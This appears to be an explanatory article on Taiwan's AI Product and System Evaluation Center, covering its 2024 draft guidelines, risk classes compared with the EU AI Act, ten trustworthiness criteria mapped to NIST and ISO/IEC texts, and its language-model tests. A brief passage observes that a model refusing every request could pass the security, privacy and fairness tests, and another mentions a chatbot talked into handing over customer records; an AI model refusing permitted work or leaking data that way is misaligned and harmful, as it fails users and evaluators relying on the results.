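# The AI evaluation framework of Taiwan's AI Product and System Evaluation Center (AIEC)

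## What the guidelines are and which AI systems they cover

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (數位發展部) tests AI products and large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, through the AI Product and System Evaluation Center (AIEC, or simply the AI Evaluation Center). AIEC's framework is a set of voluntary draft guidelines from March 2024, which sort AI systems into four classes by risk, name ten criteria of trustworthy AI and set out tests for language models. According to the ministry's April 2026 report to parliament, companies had submitted 90 products and models by the end of 2025, and AIEC had tested another 77 open-source language models on its own initiative.

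### The structure of AIEC

The Taiwan AI Action Plan 2.0, the government's programme for 2023 to 2026, included founding such a centre among its tasks. The ministry launched AIEC on 6 December 2023. The day comes from *2023 Ministry of Digital Affairs launches AI product and system evaluation center* (2023), by Taipei Tech, the university that hosted the launch. The month comes from *赴英國參訪國家量測基準中心（NPL）討論AI評測合作議題*, a report on a trip to London by two ministry officials, 林 and 鍾 (2024). Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, attended the launch, as did developers of language models including Meta, Microsoft and Taiwan's own TAIDE project. By then the ministry had begun trial tests and had a preliminary list of test items, under the same ten headings later used in the guidelines.

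The guidelines are the Administration for Digital Industries' *人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引(草案)* (2024), in English the "AI Product and System Evaluation Reference Guidelines (Draft)". The administration is the part of the ministry responsible for the digital economy. The title page lists the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a large applied-research institute, and the National Institute of Cyber Security as executing bodies. The guidelines define AIEC only by its steering committee, which sets policy for the evaluation system, its technical review group, which helps to make the test items sound and complete, and its upkeep of a website.

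The draft's definitions separate testing from verification and accreditation. A developer applies to a test laboratory, which tests the system. A verification body then judges the written results, and an accreditation body vouches for the competence of those who do the work. Timmy Lin, presenting the scheme, described a similar division of labour, in which the steering committee decides what to evaluate, that choice guides the development of the test tools, and the laboratories apply the tools and issue the reports. Tang called it a two-tier system and spoke of a government pilot laboratory alongside private ones.

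The Ministry of Digital Affairs planned to set up the verification bodies and laboratories in 2024, and said in a press release that spring that the work was under way. How far the work got is unclear. In the April 2026 report, the ministry presents AIEC itself as the third-party tester, and the passage on the centre doesn't give the number of private laboratories.

### The draft of March 2024

The draft is 29 pages long and has three main parts. The specification defines risk, the four risk classes and the ten criteria. The recommended measures are a long checklist for companies, from risk management to staff training. The test baseline sets out test steps, which in this first version cover only large language models.

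Risk, in the specification, has five sources:

- third-party software, hardware or data whose makers manage risk badly or work behind closed doors;
- opaque models, which make any assessment harder;
- uses that the developer did not foresee, including risks that appear only once a system is running and training further;
- the gap between results in a controlled test and results in the field;
- output that drifts away from what people expect of the system.

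Although these headings are sensible, the guidelines classify a system's risk only by what people use it for. For example, an opaque model built with unvetted third-party data is low risk if it filters spam.

The draft broadly defines an AI product or system as anything that uses machine computation to carry out tasks without relying entirely on direct human operation, and that learns or infers from its input to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A firm that commissions a system from someone else can count as its developer.

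The scope is much narrower than the definition, because the draft is only for developers in the five industries under the ministry: information, telecommunications, communications (roughly, broadcasting), cybersecurity and the internet. Banks, hospitals and carmakers are outside it, although the foreword justifies the guidelines with the examples of a self-driving car that fails to recognise an object and hackers who defeat a bank's face recognition. Some of those sectors have their own rules. For example, the financial regulator issued AI guidelines for banks and other financial firms in June 2024, according to the law firm Lee and Li in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide to AI law in many countries. The draft's closing chapter also addresses government agencies at every level, which is hard to reconcile with a scope of five industries.

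The draft is voluntary by its own terms and contains no penalties. A company that wants to show conformity can work out its system's risk class, consult the ten criteria and submit the system for testing. Two of the four bibliography entries are existing Taiwanese schemes, one for voluntary security tests of mobile apps and the other for a security label on connected devices. The chain of developer, laboratory and verification body probably comes from these schemes.

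According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, Meta and OpenAI gave preliminary agreement at a meeting on 17 April 2024 to submit language models to AIEC.

It is unclear whether a final version of the guidelines exists. In the same press release, the ministry described the guidelines as released, and in May 2026 Lee and Li's lawyers described them as established. Neither gave a version number or date. The only dated text found so far is the March 2024 draft. The ministry, the administration or AIEC can amend the guidelines just by announcing the change, so a revision could have received little publicity.

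### The four risk classes

The class decides what a developer should do next.

| Risk class | Examples in the 2024 draft | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Manipulation of people's behaviour that causes physical or psychological harm; social scoring; mass biometric identification in law enforcement | A ban on use |
| High | Critical infrastructure; remote biometric identification; grading and admissions; recruitment and management of workers; credit scoring and welfare benefits; lie detection, crime prevention and bail assessment; visas and border control; automated sentencing | Possible evaluation, depending on the field of use, against criteria that may include all ten |
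| Limited | Chatbots; emotion recognition and biometric categorisation; deepfakes and other synthetic content | The company decides whether to evaluate, and should warn people beforehand of negative effects the interaction could have |
| Low | Video games; spam filters; anything not listed above | The company manages the system itself |

The draft is voluntary and gives nobody the power to stop a social scoring system. The "ban" in the top row therefore only states what the ministry thinks developers should not build, and any enforceable prohibition has to come from another law. The draft is also loosely worded on high-risk systems, which "may" undergo evaluation according to their field, and it has no table showing which criteria apply to each field.

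In the planned test software, the person running the test picks the risk level from a menu, along with the field of use and the items to test. No authority assigns the level, so a company that would prefer limited risk to high risk makes the decision itself. The draft provides no way to appeal or review that decision.

### How the classes compare with the EU AI Act

The administration took the four classes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act. Legislators changed a good deal of the proposal before the EU adopted the Act in June 2024, three months after the Taiwanese draft, but they kept the four classes. Article 5 of the adopted Act lists the prohibited practices, Article 6 and two annexes define high-risk systems, Article 50 imposes transparency duties on systems such as chatbots and deepfake generators, and most other systems have few duties or none.

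The rules for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation changed the most between the 2021 proposal and the adopted Act. Emotion recognition infers feelings from a face, a voice or other bodily data, while biometric categorisation uses such data to sort people into groups. Outside areas such as policing and border control, the 2021 proposal required little more than informing the people exposed to these systems, which is why the Taiwanese draft groups them with chatbots. Article 5 of the adopted Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans biometric categorisation that aims to deduce a person's race, political opinions or sexual orientation, for example. Annex III classifies emotion recognition in other settings as high-risk, along with categorisation by sensitive or protected attributes that Article 5 does not ban.

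In the EU, a telephone company may not use software to read the mood of its call-centre staff from their voices. The 2024 draft classes this use as limited risk and lets the company decide whether the software needs an evaluation. If the company uses the same software on its customers, the system is high-risk in the EU but still limited risk in Taiwan.

Crime prediction shows a smaller shift of the same kind. The adopted Act prohibits predicting that a person will commit an offence based solely on profiling or personality traits, whereas the draft lists crime prevention as an ordinary high-risk use. On social scoring, the draft happens to be closer to the adopted Act than to the Commission's proposal, on which it was modelled. The proposal would have banned only scoring by or on behalf of public authorities. The adopted Act also bans scoring by private companies, and the Taiwanese entry is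 not limited to public authorities either.

Medical AI is another gap. The EU's high-risk tier includes AI that is part of a product already under strict safety law, such as many medical devices. The draft has only the list of high-risk uses and treats everything else as low risk. Read literally, that includes a model that diagnoses cancer. The restriction to five industries reduces the problem, since hospitals are not among them, but a software company that writes diagnostic tools could well be in the information industry, which is covered.

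The risk classes also have different consequences in the EU and Taiwan. In the EU, the provider of a high-risk system is legally required to manage risks, keep documentation and ensure human oversight, and must complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. In Taiwan, the same system may undergo an evaluation. The warnings for limited-risk systems also differ. The EU requires people to be told that they are dealing with a machine, while Taiwan's warning concerns the possible ill effects of doing so, so a company could satisfy either without satisfying the other.

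Finally, the adopted Act has separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different uses. These duties apply whatever the tier of the products that companies build on the models. Neither the 2021 proposal nor the 2024 draft has a chapter on such models. This is a weakness in the draft because its only tests are for language models, and a language model on its own has no particular use and so no obvious class.

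### What happens to an ordinary chatbot

If an internet company in Taipei puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about orders, the guidelines apply, because the company is in one of the five industries and the chatbot fits the definition of an AI product. Chatbots are limited risk, so the company should warn users of possible negative effects and can decide whether to have an evaluation. The tests in the test baseline are all for language models, and the administration recommends them for high-risk products but lets the makers of limited-risk and low-risk products choose. Chatbots, the most familiar kind of language-model product, therefore don't have to undergo any of these tests.

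If the company uses the same model in a tool that screens job applications, the risk class becomes high, and the administration then recommends the tests. A company that ignores this recommendation breaks no rule in the draft.

The risk class seems to matter less in practice than in the guidelines. It depends on how a system is used, so it can hardly have been the reason AIEC tested its 77 open-source models, which it evaluated apart from any product. Companies that submit products presumably want a result to show to customers, and neither kind of testing requires the four classes.

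A risk class triggers a compulsory test only under the guidelines that the New Taipei City Government (新北市政府, 2025) issued on a trial basis for its own agencies and schools on 14 August 2025. These guidelines use the same four-level scheme, and a high-risk system must be tested by either the city's information-security laboratory or AIEC before an agency can use it. They also fill some of the gaps described above by listing medical diagnosis as high risk and forbidding agencies to develop systems for preventive policing based on predicted behaviour. Their examples do not include emotion recognition. A customer-service chatbot remains limited risk, and the agency only has to make clear that the content comes from AI.

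### The AI Basic Act and the 2026 risk framework

Taiwan had no general AI law when the administration wrote the draft. The president promulgated one, the AI Basic Act, on 14 January 2026, and its twenty articles took effect the same day, according to the official notice, *制定人工智慧基本法* (2026). The National Science and Technology Council is the central authority for the Act, and each ministry or agency handles matters in the sector it supervises.

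The Act directs the government and, as Lee and Li's lawyers note in the Chambers guide, imposes no obligations on the private sector. The government must avoid AI applications that harm people's lives, liberty or property, disrupt social order, national security or the environment, or break the law on matters such as discrimination and false advertising. High-risk products must carry warnings. The Ministry of Digital Affairs and other authorities are to provide or recommend tools and methods for assessing AI, and AIEC is an obvious candidate to supply them. Under Article 16, the ministry is to promote a risk classification framework that fits with international standards. Under Article 17, the government must settle who is liable for high-risk AI and set up remedies, compensation or insurance.

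On 21 May 2026 the cabinet announced a committee to oversee the Act, and Premier Cho Jung-tai gave government agencies until July to complete AI risk assessments and a year to issue internal control rules (Chung, 2026, *Executive Yuan announces new AI committee*). The ministry had already begun talks with the labour, finance, health and education regulators, which were to use its risk checklist first.

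Version 1.0 of the ministry's *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026), or "AI Risk Classification Framework", came out on 7 July 2026. Sector regulators must follow its procedure when they write risk-based rules under Article 16. For companies and the public it is reference material, so it will affect a company only through what that company's regulator requires. The framework does not cover military AI.

A regulator works through four steps for each use of AI in its sector.

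1. **Inventory.** The regulator records what the system is for, which technology it uses and whom it affects.
2. **Identification.** It checks the use against 20 types of risk. Eight concern technical design, such as security holes, bias and false output. Six concern operation and human interaction, such as over-reliance, deepfake fraud and AI agents that exceed their authority. The last six are effects on society and the environment, from job losses to information manipulation.
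3. **Assessment.** It asks whether the use could cause severe harm to national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment. If so, the use is high-risk.
4. **Response.** It compares the risks with existing law and other measures, and fills the gaps.

In the third step, the regulator must judge the inherent risk without considering existing safeguards, and a possibility of harm is enough. For example, a health regulator may not call a diagnostic tool harmless on the grounds that device licensing already covers it. The regulator considers licensing in the fourth step, when it decides whether anything more is necessary. The regulator can also conclude that severe harm is still hard to judge, in which case it must monitor the use and assess it again at the next inventory.

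In the fourth step, a regulator can choose from a wide range of measures. The milder ones are industry codes, advice for small firms and training. Under the stricter ones, the regulator can demand documents, require AI content to be labelled, or require approval in advance, including a risk assessment by a recognised third party. For high-risk uses, it must require warnings and provide for liability and compensation. If a use could cause the harms in Article 5 and no current technique can control the risk, the regulator must restrict or ban it under the laws of its own sector. The ministry also wants regulators to weigh the drawbacks of not using AI, and describes promoting innovation as the core of the framework.

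The newer scheme does not use the four classes of the 2024 draft. It only separates high-risk uses from the rest, and prohibition is now one possible response instead of a class with its own list. The ministry did not say what happens to the older scheme, so both now exist.

The 2024 draft and the 2026 framework can classify the same system differently. The draft treats every chatbot as limited risk, while under the framework a chatbot's risk class depends on what it talks about. The ministry's examples of severe harm include deaths and injuries from wrong disaster guidance or public-health messages, so a regulator could well classify a chatbot that advises people during a typhoon as high-risk, but not one that answers questions about orders. That seems better than putting both in the same class. Emotion recognition has no fixed class under the framework either, though the ministry's examples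 of severe harm to basic rights include abuse of biometric technology. The framework is less predictable than the draft, however. A developer could quickly look up its system's class in the draft, but now it must wait for a regulator to work through the steps, and two regulators may judge similar systems differently.

The framework does not mention AIEC. Recognised third parties may carry out assessments, and these could include AIEC, but the ministry left the choice open. Three months earlier, in its report to parliament, the ministry had offered the centre's advice, technical support and testing to other ministries that need evaluation schemes because of the Basic Act. The likely fields were children, gender equality, human rights and local Taiwanese content. Any sector regulator with the legal powers could go further and make an AIEC test a condition of use for high-risk systems, as New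 Taipei did.

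## The ten criteria and their counterparts in NIST, ISO/IEC and EU texts

Under the 2024 draft, a laboratory can judge a high-risk system against as many as ten criteria of trustworthy AI. The Administration for Digital Industries took most of them from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) and an earlier draft of it. The framework is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. According to *Day 18：AIEC 十大評測項目* (熊熊工程師, 2026), a blog post for software developers, AIEC's website still listed the same ten criteria in September 2026.

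### What each criterion means

The Administration for Digital Industries defines the criteria as follows. The examples are illustrations and not part of the draft.

- Safety covers what could happen if part of the system fails and how the people in charge would respond, so that the system doesn't harm people, property or the environment. A delivery robot whose camera dies should stop.
- Explainability is whether someone can find a cause, or at least a describable relationship, that links a model's input to its output. If a telephone company's fraud filter blocks a call, its engineers should be able to tell which features of the call set it off.
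- Resilience (彈性) is the ability to adapt to different environments, needs and conditions, and to grow. A customer-service system has it if the company can add a product line without rebuilding the system.
- Fairness means equal treatment of groups and individuals, without bias over race, gender, political leaning or disability, for example. A tool that screens job applications should not change its score when only the applicant's gender changes.
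- Accuracy is how close the output comes to the true result. The developer must choose suitable metrics and avoid underfitting, where a model does badly even on its training data, and overfitting, where it does well only on that data. A spam filter that catches 99% of the spam in its training set and 60% of new spam is overfitted.
- Transparency corrects the imbalance of information between a system's operator and its users, who may otherwise make wrong assumptions about its purpose, training data or design. The maker of a translation tool might disclose that it trained the tool on news articles, so that customers think twice before using it for contracts.
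- Accountability makes the developer answerable for the system's behaviour. The responsible party must be able to trace and explain decisions and must bear the consequences. If a chatbot quotes a wrong price, the company should be able to find out which version of the model did so and who approved it.
- Reliability is how little a model's performance varies under interference, noise or abnormal input. Speech recognition should still work on a busy street.
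- Privacy concerns the facts that others can obtain about a person, such as state of health, personal data or credit. Developers should grade the severity of possible harm to privacy. A model that recites a stranger's telephone number from its training data does badly here.
- Security is the protection of the system's resources, functions and data against attack, unauthorised access and misuse. A stranger should not be able to talk a company's chatbot into handing over customer records.

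### The nearest counterparts abroad

The administration does not pair any of the ten criteria with a foreign text, and it cites the EU AI Act only for the risk classes. The table below therefore matches the criteria by comparing definitions, and some matches are loose.

The NIST column uses the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI from *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The EU column uses Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which set out the requirements a high-risk system must meet before a provider can sell it.

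The ISO/IEC column is harder to fill because the two international standards bodies spread the subject over several documents. ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020) is a survey of trustworthiness in AI. ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) is a quality model, a tree of properties that evaluators can measure, and ISO/IEC TS 25058 (2024) gives advice on evaluating each of those properties. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) covers how an organisation manages its AI. Trenta (2024) explains in *AI Evaluation and ISO Standards* that an organisation manages its AI under 42001 and uses 25059 and TS 25058 to assess the quality of a particular system.

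| Criterion in the 2024 draft | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC texts | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safe | Health and safety risk mitigation (25059) | Article 9, risk management |
| Explainability | Explainable and interpretable | Explainability (TR 24028); no separate property in 25059 | Article 13, output that the deployer can interpret |
| Resilience | No close match, despite the shared word | Functional adaptability; flexibility (25059) | No close match |
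| Fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Part of societal and ethical risk mitigation (25059) | Article 10, checks of data for bias |
| Accuracy | Part of valid and reliable | Functional correctness (25059) | Article 15, accuracy |
| Transparency | Accountable and transparent | Transparency (25059) | Article 13, information for the deployer |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Roles and responsibilities (42001) | Articles 11 and 12, technical documentation and logs |
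| Reliability | Robustness, a part of valid and reliable | Robustness (25059) | Article 15, robustness |
| Privacy | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy (TR 24028); confidentiality (25059) | No separate duty in these articles; EU data protection law applies |
| Security | Secure and resilient | Security (25059) | Article 15, cybersecurity |

The table does not show that the NIST characteristics and the Taiwanese criteria are structured differently. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as a precondition for the other characteristics, and expects conflicts among them. For example, techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate when data are sparse. The Taiwanese draft lists its criteria without making any of them a precondition for the others. It mentions trade-offs only in a recommendation that companies document them for high-risk uses. If a developer makes a model more private but less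 accurate, the draft gives the laboratory no way to decide whether the system has improved.

### Where the definitions come from

NIST's seven characteristics contain eleven adjectives: valid, reliable, safe, secure, resilient, accountable, transparent, explainable, interpretable, privacy-enhanced and fair. AIEC's ten criteria cover all of these except "valid" and "interpretable", and add accuracy, which NIST discusses under "valid and reliable".

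The definitions under those names are often older. Several follow the initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released for comment in March 2022, more closely than the final 2023 text. The administration's definition of transparency mentions an "information imbalance" between operators and consumers, which is in NIST's 2022 definition but not the 2023 one. The same is true of the factories and roads it mentions under safety, and of underfitting and overfitting under accuracy. But its definition of security resembles the 2023 wording, as does its definition of risk, which NIST describes as a composite of an event's probability and its consequences. The Taiwanese text seems to draw on both versions, perhaps because work on it began in 2022 and only parts were later updated.

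The administration's definition of privacy looks like a mistranslation of NIST's. In both versions, NIST describes privacy as norms that address, among other things, "limiting observation" and people's control over "facets of their identities", with body, data and reputation as examples. The administration describes privacy as obtaining *facts* about an individual through *limited* observation, with physical condition, personal data and credit as examples. It keeps the same elements in the same order, but comes close to describing a violation of privacy. 熊熊工程師, paraphrasing AIEC's website, explains the phrase as preventing others from piecing together private facts from scattered clues. This kind of inference is a real risk, which NIST mentions elsewhere, but privacy covers much more.

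This probably matters little in a test that only checks whether a model gives out telephone numbers, but it would matter more if a verification body had to decide a disputed case from the wording.

### Same word, different meaning

The resilience criterion differs most from its NIST counterpart. The draft's English label for 彈性 is "Resilient", but the Chinese word ordinarily means flexibility or elasticity, and the administration seems to have based its definition on the Chinese word. NIST calls a system resilient if it can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, and degrade safely when necessary. For example, a chatbot is resilient in NIST's sense if it slows down or passes customers on to human staff when its operator loses half its servers. The draft's definition is mainly about whether the operator can extend the chatbot to new products or more users. Both definitions cover changes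 in the environment, but a system could easily do well on one and badly on the other.

Even people explaining the criteria to the public define resilience differently. Shortly after the centre opened, Tang listed it as "resilience against attacks", which is close to NIST's meaning and also to what the draft calls security. 熊熊工程師 tells developers that it includes adapting to change and recovering from disturbance. Readers of a favourable resilience result would need to know which of these the laboratory tested.

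The closest match for the draft's meaning is functional adaptability, which *ISO/IEC 25059* defines as the degree to which a system can learn accurately from data or from its earlier actions and use what it learns in later predictions. The match is only partial, because the Taiwanese criterion includes changing needs, while *ISO/IEC TS 25058* adds that functional adaptability does not necessarily extend to a change in the system's objectives.

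Rewarding adaptability is also awkward in a testing scheme, because a neural network that keeps learning after the test can change in its measured properties, for better or worse. Trenta gives this as a reason why manufacturers sell some AI devices "frozen", with a guarantee that their behaviour will stay the same. Article 15 of the EU AI Act also treats continued learning as a hazard, and requires developers to guard against feedback loops in which biased output becomes new input. A self-updating system that does well on the draft's version of resilience may therefore need its other nine criteria retested sooner.

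Reliability is easier to match, because the draft's definition corresponds to a familiar idea under another name. The administration used NIST's 2022 definition of *robustness*, a measure of how sensitive a model is to uncontrolled factors, to define reliability. In its 2023 text, NIST defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Speech-recognition software that copes well with street noise but crashes regularly would be reliable under the Taiwanese definition but not under NIST's 2023 definition. The ISO/IEC quality model includes robustness in reliability, along with availability, fault tolerance and recovery after a failure.

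Accuracy means much the same in all these texts, but NIST treats it as contributing to validity, which requires objective evidence that a system meets the needs of a specific intended use. For example, a recruitment model that very accurately predicts whom a company's managers would have hired is not valid as a tool for finding good staff if those managers were poor judges of applicants. Taiwan's administration made accuracy a criterion and left validity out, so none of the ten criteria directly concerns whether a system is fit for its purpose. The measures recommended to companies partly make up for this, since they include defining the intended use and asking end users whether they find the output valid.

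Accountability also differs between the texts. The ISO/IEC quality model places it under security, next to authenticity, and defines it as tracing an action to whoever performed it. The Taiwanese draft includes tracing but also requires the developer to accept responsibility, so a log file could satisfy the ISO/IEC definition but not the draft's.

### What the ten criteria leave out

Human oversight is the largest omission from the ten criteria. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor them, override their output and stop them. NIST treats the ability to shut down or modify a system as part of safety. The ISO/IEC quality model covers oversight with two properties, user controllability and intervenability (the ability to step in to prevent harm).

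A laboratory can test part of human oversight by testing a system's control functions, and ISO/IEC TS 25058 describes how. The evaluator sends the system a correct instruction and checks that it obeys, then sends an incorrect one and checks that its state does not change. The evaluator can also time a handover to a human, count the operations it needs, and inject faults to find out whether the controls still work. AIEC seems able to run these tests, at least on products. They make less sense for a language model on its own, which has no operator yet.

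The administration does address oversight in its recommended measures. It advises companies to name the people who monitor a system, define their roles and have humans review output that may be unreliable. But these are instructions to management, so a product could score well on all ten criteria without anyone having checked that its operator can switch it off, unless the laboratory chose to count that as safety.

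The draft has a smaller gap on training data. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to use relevant and sufficiently representative data and to examine them for bias. The draft mentions data under accuracy, transparency and privacy, but does not make data quality a criterion.

The list is also narrower than other Taiwanese lists. As 熊熊工程師 points out, five of the seven principles in the AI Basic Act have clear counterparts among the ten criteria. The two without are human autonomy, and sustainable development and well-being. The draft came out almost two years before the Act, but the ideas were already circulating. The National Science and Technology Council derived the same seven principles from the OECD's recommendation on AI and its own research guidelines, and uses them in a self-assessment form for applicants to its 2025 AI research programme. The administration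 mentions the OECD text in its foreword. ISO/IEC may also add sustainability to their model, as the draft second edition of 25059, which is out for comment among their members, includes environmental sustainability.

### Tang's account of the sources

Presenting the scheme as digital minister, Tang said its assessment items were basically "a union" of those from NIST, ISO and the EU, along with some from MITRE ATLAS. ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, kept by the American non-profit MITRE. Tang added that some items could be tested more or less automatically, while others needed input from society or expert review.

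The draft's reference list supports only part of this. It contains only the NIST framework, the EU AI Act and the two Taiwanese schemes for apps and connected devices, with no ISO standard and no ATLAS. The foreword mentions ISO/IEC's 2020 overview of trustworthy AI and ISO 42001, but only as background in a survey of work by other countries and organisations.

The ten criteria don't seem to be a union of the NIST, ISO/IEC and EU lists, because they leave out the EU's human oversight and ISO/IEC's controllability. All ten names appear in NIST's framework alone. Some ISO/IEC material did come in indirectly through NIST, which takes its definitions of accuracy, reliability, robustness and safety from the ISO/IEC vocabulary TS 5723. The administration's phrase about closeness to the true result resembles that vocabulary's definition of accuracy.

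Tang's remark accompanied a slide, and the items on it may have been more detailed than the ten headings. ATLAS would be far more useful for choosing attacks to try on a model than for naming criteria. The draft's security test uses one well-known kind of attack but doesn't credit a source. Tang also suggested that AIEC tests for a broader range of AI risks than any other such centre in the world. The ten headings may be that broad, but the draft contains tests for only five of them.

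### The recommended measures

The longest part of the draft is a list of 94 numbered measures for companies, in five groups.

The 17 risk management measures cover deciding how much risk the company will tolerate, documenting the decision, reviewing it regularly and retiring systems that exceed the limit. Another 23 measures cover the evaluation of products and systems, including planning experiments, comparing a system with human performance and repeating the evaluation against all ten criteria after release. Most of the 25 measures in the third group, "third-party assessment", concern the models, data and software that a company gets from others, rather than outside auditors. Sixteen measures cover continuing operation, including incident plans, backups, an inventory of AI systems and redress for people harmed by a system. The last 13 cover training and whistleblowing.

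Much of this comes from the NIST AI RMF Playbook, a companion to NIST's framework that suggests actions under four headings: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The borrowing is easiest to see in *Govern*, where NIST describes a typical way of scoring risk as "risk ≈ impact x likelihood". The administration gives the same formula, including the "≈" sign.

To calculate the risk score, a company rates impact and likelihood, for example from 1 to 5, and multiplies them. A failure that cuts off emergency calls might get 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood, for a score of 5. A chatbot that often gives the wrong opening hours might get 2 and 4, for a score of 8. Few people would put the opening hours first, so the score can only be a rough guide. NIST also suggests placing the score on a scale, such as red, amber and green, and using the result to decide how much oversight a system gets. The administration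 recommends tolerance levels with matching oversight, but never connects the score to its own four risk classes. A system classed as low-risk, such as a video game, can therefore have a high risk score, and the draft doesn't explain whether the class or the score should count for more.

Other measures are close to translations of NIST's text. When a company retires a system, NIST suggests that it keep whatever is necessary to understand or run the system later, such as predictions, explanations, intermediate input features, and usernames and passwords. The administration's list has the same items in the same order. Both texts recommend separating development from testing so that someone independent can correct the system's course, and protecting insiders who report serious problems. The draft also includes NIST's four topics for staff training: the law, possible harms, company policy and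 the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Each topic is numbered as a separate measure, apparently through a formatting slip, so the real number of measures is closer to 90.

Translation also causes a problem here. NIST's abbreviation TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, all of which a developer can do. The administration translates "verification" as 認證, which its own definitions reserve for the accreditation of people and organisations. Read strictly, the measure would have companies accredit their own products. Presumably nobody reads it that way, but the scheme's division of labour depends on these terms.

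The administration also used NIST's material for a different purpose, as the basis of a scheme in which verification bodies judge whether AI systems conform. NIST describes the Playbook as voluntary and not a checklist, and invites organisations to take as many or as few suggestions as they like. In the 2022 draft, NIST also warned against using the framework "in any way to certify an AI system". The criteria may still work for judging conformity if AIEC supplies good tests and pass marks for them. The measures are less suitable, because they concern how a company behaves and Taiwan's draft has no procedure for auditing them. A company that wants outside proof of good management would do better with ISO/IEC 42001, for which certification already exists; 熊熊工程師 mentions a first Taiwanese company that has passed.

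The administration left out some of NIST's suggestions. The draft has no counterpart to the advice on diverse teams, which takes up half of one of the six parts of *Govern*. It also omits opt-outs for users, rewards for people who report flaws, and red-teaming, in which independent experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. The omission of red-teaming is the most surprising, given how much of AIEC's work is on language models. NIST may soon drop the advice on diversity too. It is revising the framework, and the White House told it in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, misinformation, and climate change. NIST is due to update the Playbook after that revision.

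## How the criteria are turned into tests of language models

The test baseline in the 2024 draft describes how to test large language models by giving them questions and checking their answers. The Administration for Digital Industries wrote tests for five of the ten criteria: accuracy, reliability, security, privacy and fairness.

### A test run, step by step

The developer first gives the laboratory access to the model through a standard API, which lets one program send text to another and receive a reply. The administration's sample code asks OpenAI's servers to translate an English sentence into Traditional Chinese and collects the answer. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' 2024 transcript *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, Tang also invited companies to let AIEC test models before release. Tang said that AIEC didn't need permission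 to test open-weight models, which anyone can download, but would prefer an agreement.

The developer also supplies five settings, so that the laboratory tests the model in the same configuration as the product:

- *temperature*, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word;
- *top_p*, which restricts that choice to the likeliest words;
- *max_tokens*, which caps the length of the answer;
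- *frequency_penalty*, which makes a word less likely each time it appears;
- *presence_penalty*, which makes a word less likely once it has appeared at all.

A model gives almost the same answer every time when the temperature is near zero, but at a high temperature it can pass a question on one run and fail it on the next. The list of five settings leaves out the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a chatbot, which can change its behaviour more than any of the five.

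Once the tester has chosen the items, risk level and field of use, the tool sends the prompts, checks the answers and displays the share that are correct. The sample code handles one prompt and one answer at a time, so it wouldn't detect a chatbot that drifts from its instructions during a long conversation.

If a request fails, the sample code is meant to return an empty answer. The draft has no rule for scoring empty answers. An empty answer would fail a vocabulary test but pass a privacy test, since it contains no personal data. A model that refused every request could likewise pass the security, privacy and fairness tests.

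### Why five criteria have no test

The draft has no tests for safety, explainability, resilience, transparency or accountability. The administration limited the first version of the tool to items that a computer can test automatically, which matches Tang's distinction between those items and those that need expert review or input from society.

This explanation is reasonable for most of the five. No prompt can establish who at a company will answer for a model's mistakes, and someone has to read the developer's disclosures to judge transparency. Testing safety often requires on-site trials. The explanation is weaker for resilience, because a tool could at least test whether a model can handle an unfamiliar subject.

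Tang planned to hold citizens' assemblies on the items that need public input. The assemblies would establish, for example, what people in Taiwan mean by information integrity, and AIEC could then use that definition in later evaluations. But the two groups of items overlap. The administration allows human help in checking the privacy and fairness answers, and fairness arguably needs public input more than any other criterion, since people disagree about what is unfair.

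### Accuracy: a test of Taiwanese vocabulary

The laboratory compiles a bank of words typical of Taiwan: concrete nouns, abstract nouns, verbs, adjectives and terms from particular fields. It then checks whether the model uses them.

In Tang's example, the model has to translate a request for potatoes from English. It should write 馬鈴薯, the usual word in Taiwan, and not 土豆, which means potato in much of mainland China but often peanut in Taiwan. AIEC took the vocabulary from official and common usage. It planned to show developers only a sample of the questions, which makes it harder to train a model on the answers.

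The draft defines accuracy as closeness to the true result, but the test measures this only where the wrong word changes the meaning, as in the potato example. A model could pass even if it wrongly said, in Taiwanese Mandarin, that Taichung is the capital, and could fail for using the mainland word for software in a correct explanation of a computing problem. When Meta's representative asked about local standards, Tang called the accuracy criterion "somewhat domestic" and said it was the only one missing from NIST's list. This may be why the administration turned a general criterion into a test of local word choice.

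A vocabulary test can still help a Taiwanese company choose a chatbot, but its result should not be called accuracy. AIEC has also used junior high school exam questions, according to the ministry's October 2025 report to parliament. These come closer to testing accuracy because they have right and wrong answers.

### Reliability: keywords and typing errors

The administration proposes three reliability tests, all using the same kind of vocabulary. In the keyword test, the laboratory chooses several words, writes a short text around them, and checks whether the model can identify them.

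1. The tester picks 颱風 (typhoon), 捷運 (metro) and 便當 (boxed lunch) from the word bank.
2. The tester produces a short text: "The typhoon stopped the metro, so the office ordered boxed lunches for everyone who had made it in."
3. The model receives the text and a request for its keywords.
4. The tool compares the model's keywords with the three original words.

A model passes if it returns all three words on the list. A model that returns "typhoon, metro, office" has understood the text but missed one of them. The administration doesn't explain whether two out of three is enough, or whether a synonym counts.

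The larger problem is that this test measures reading comprehension rather than reliability. In the draft, reliability means coping with interference, and the text about the typhoon contains none.

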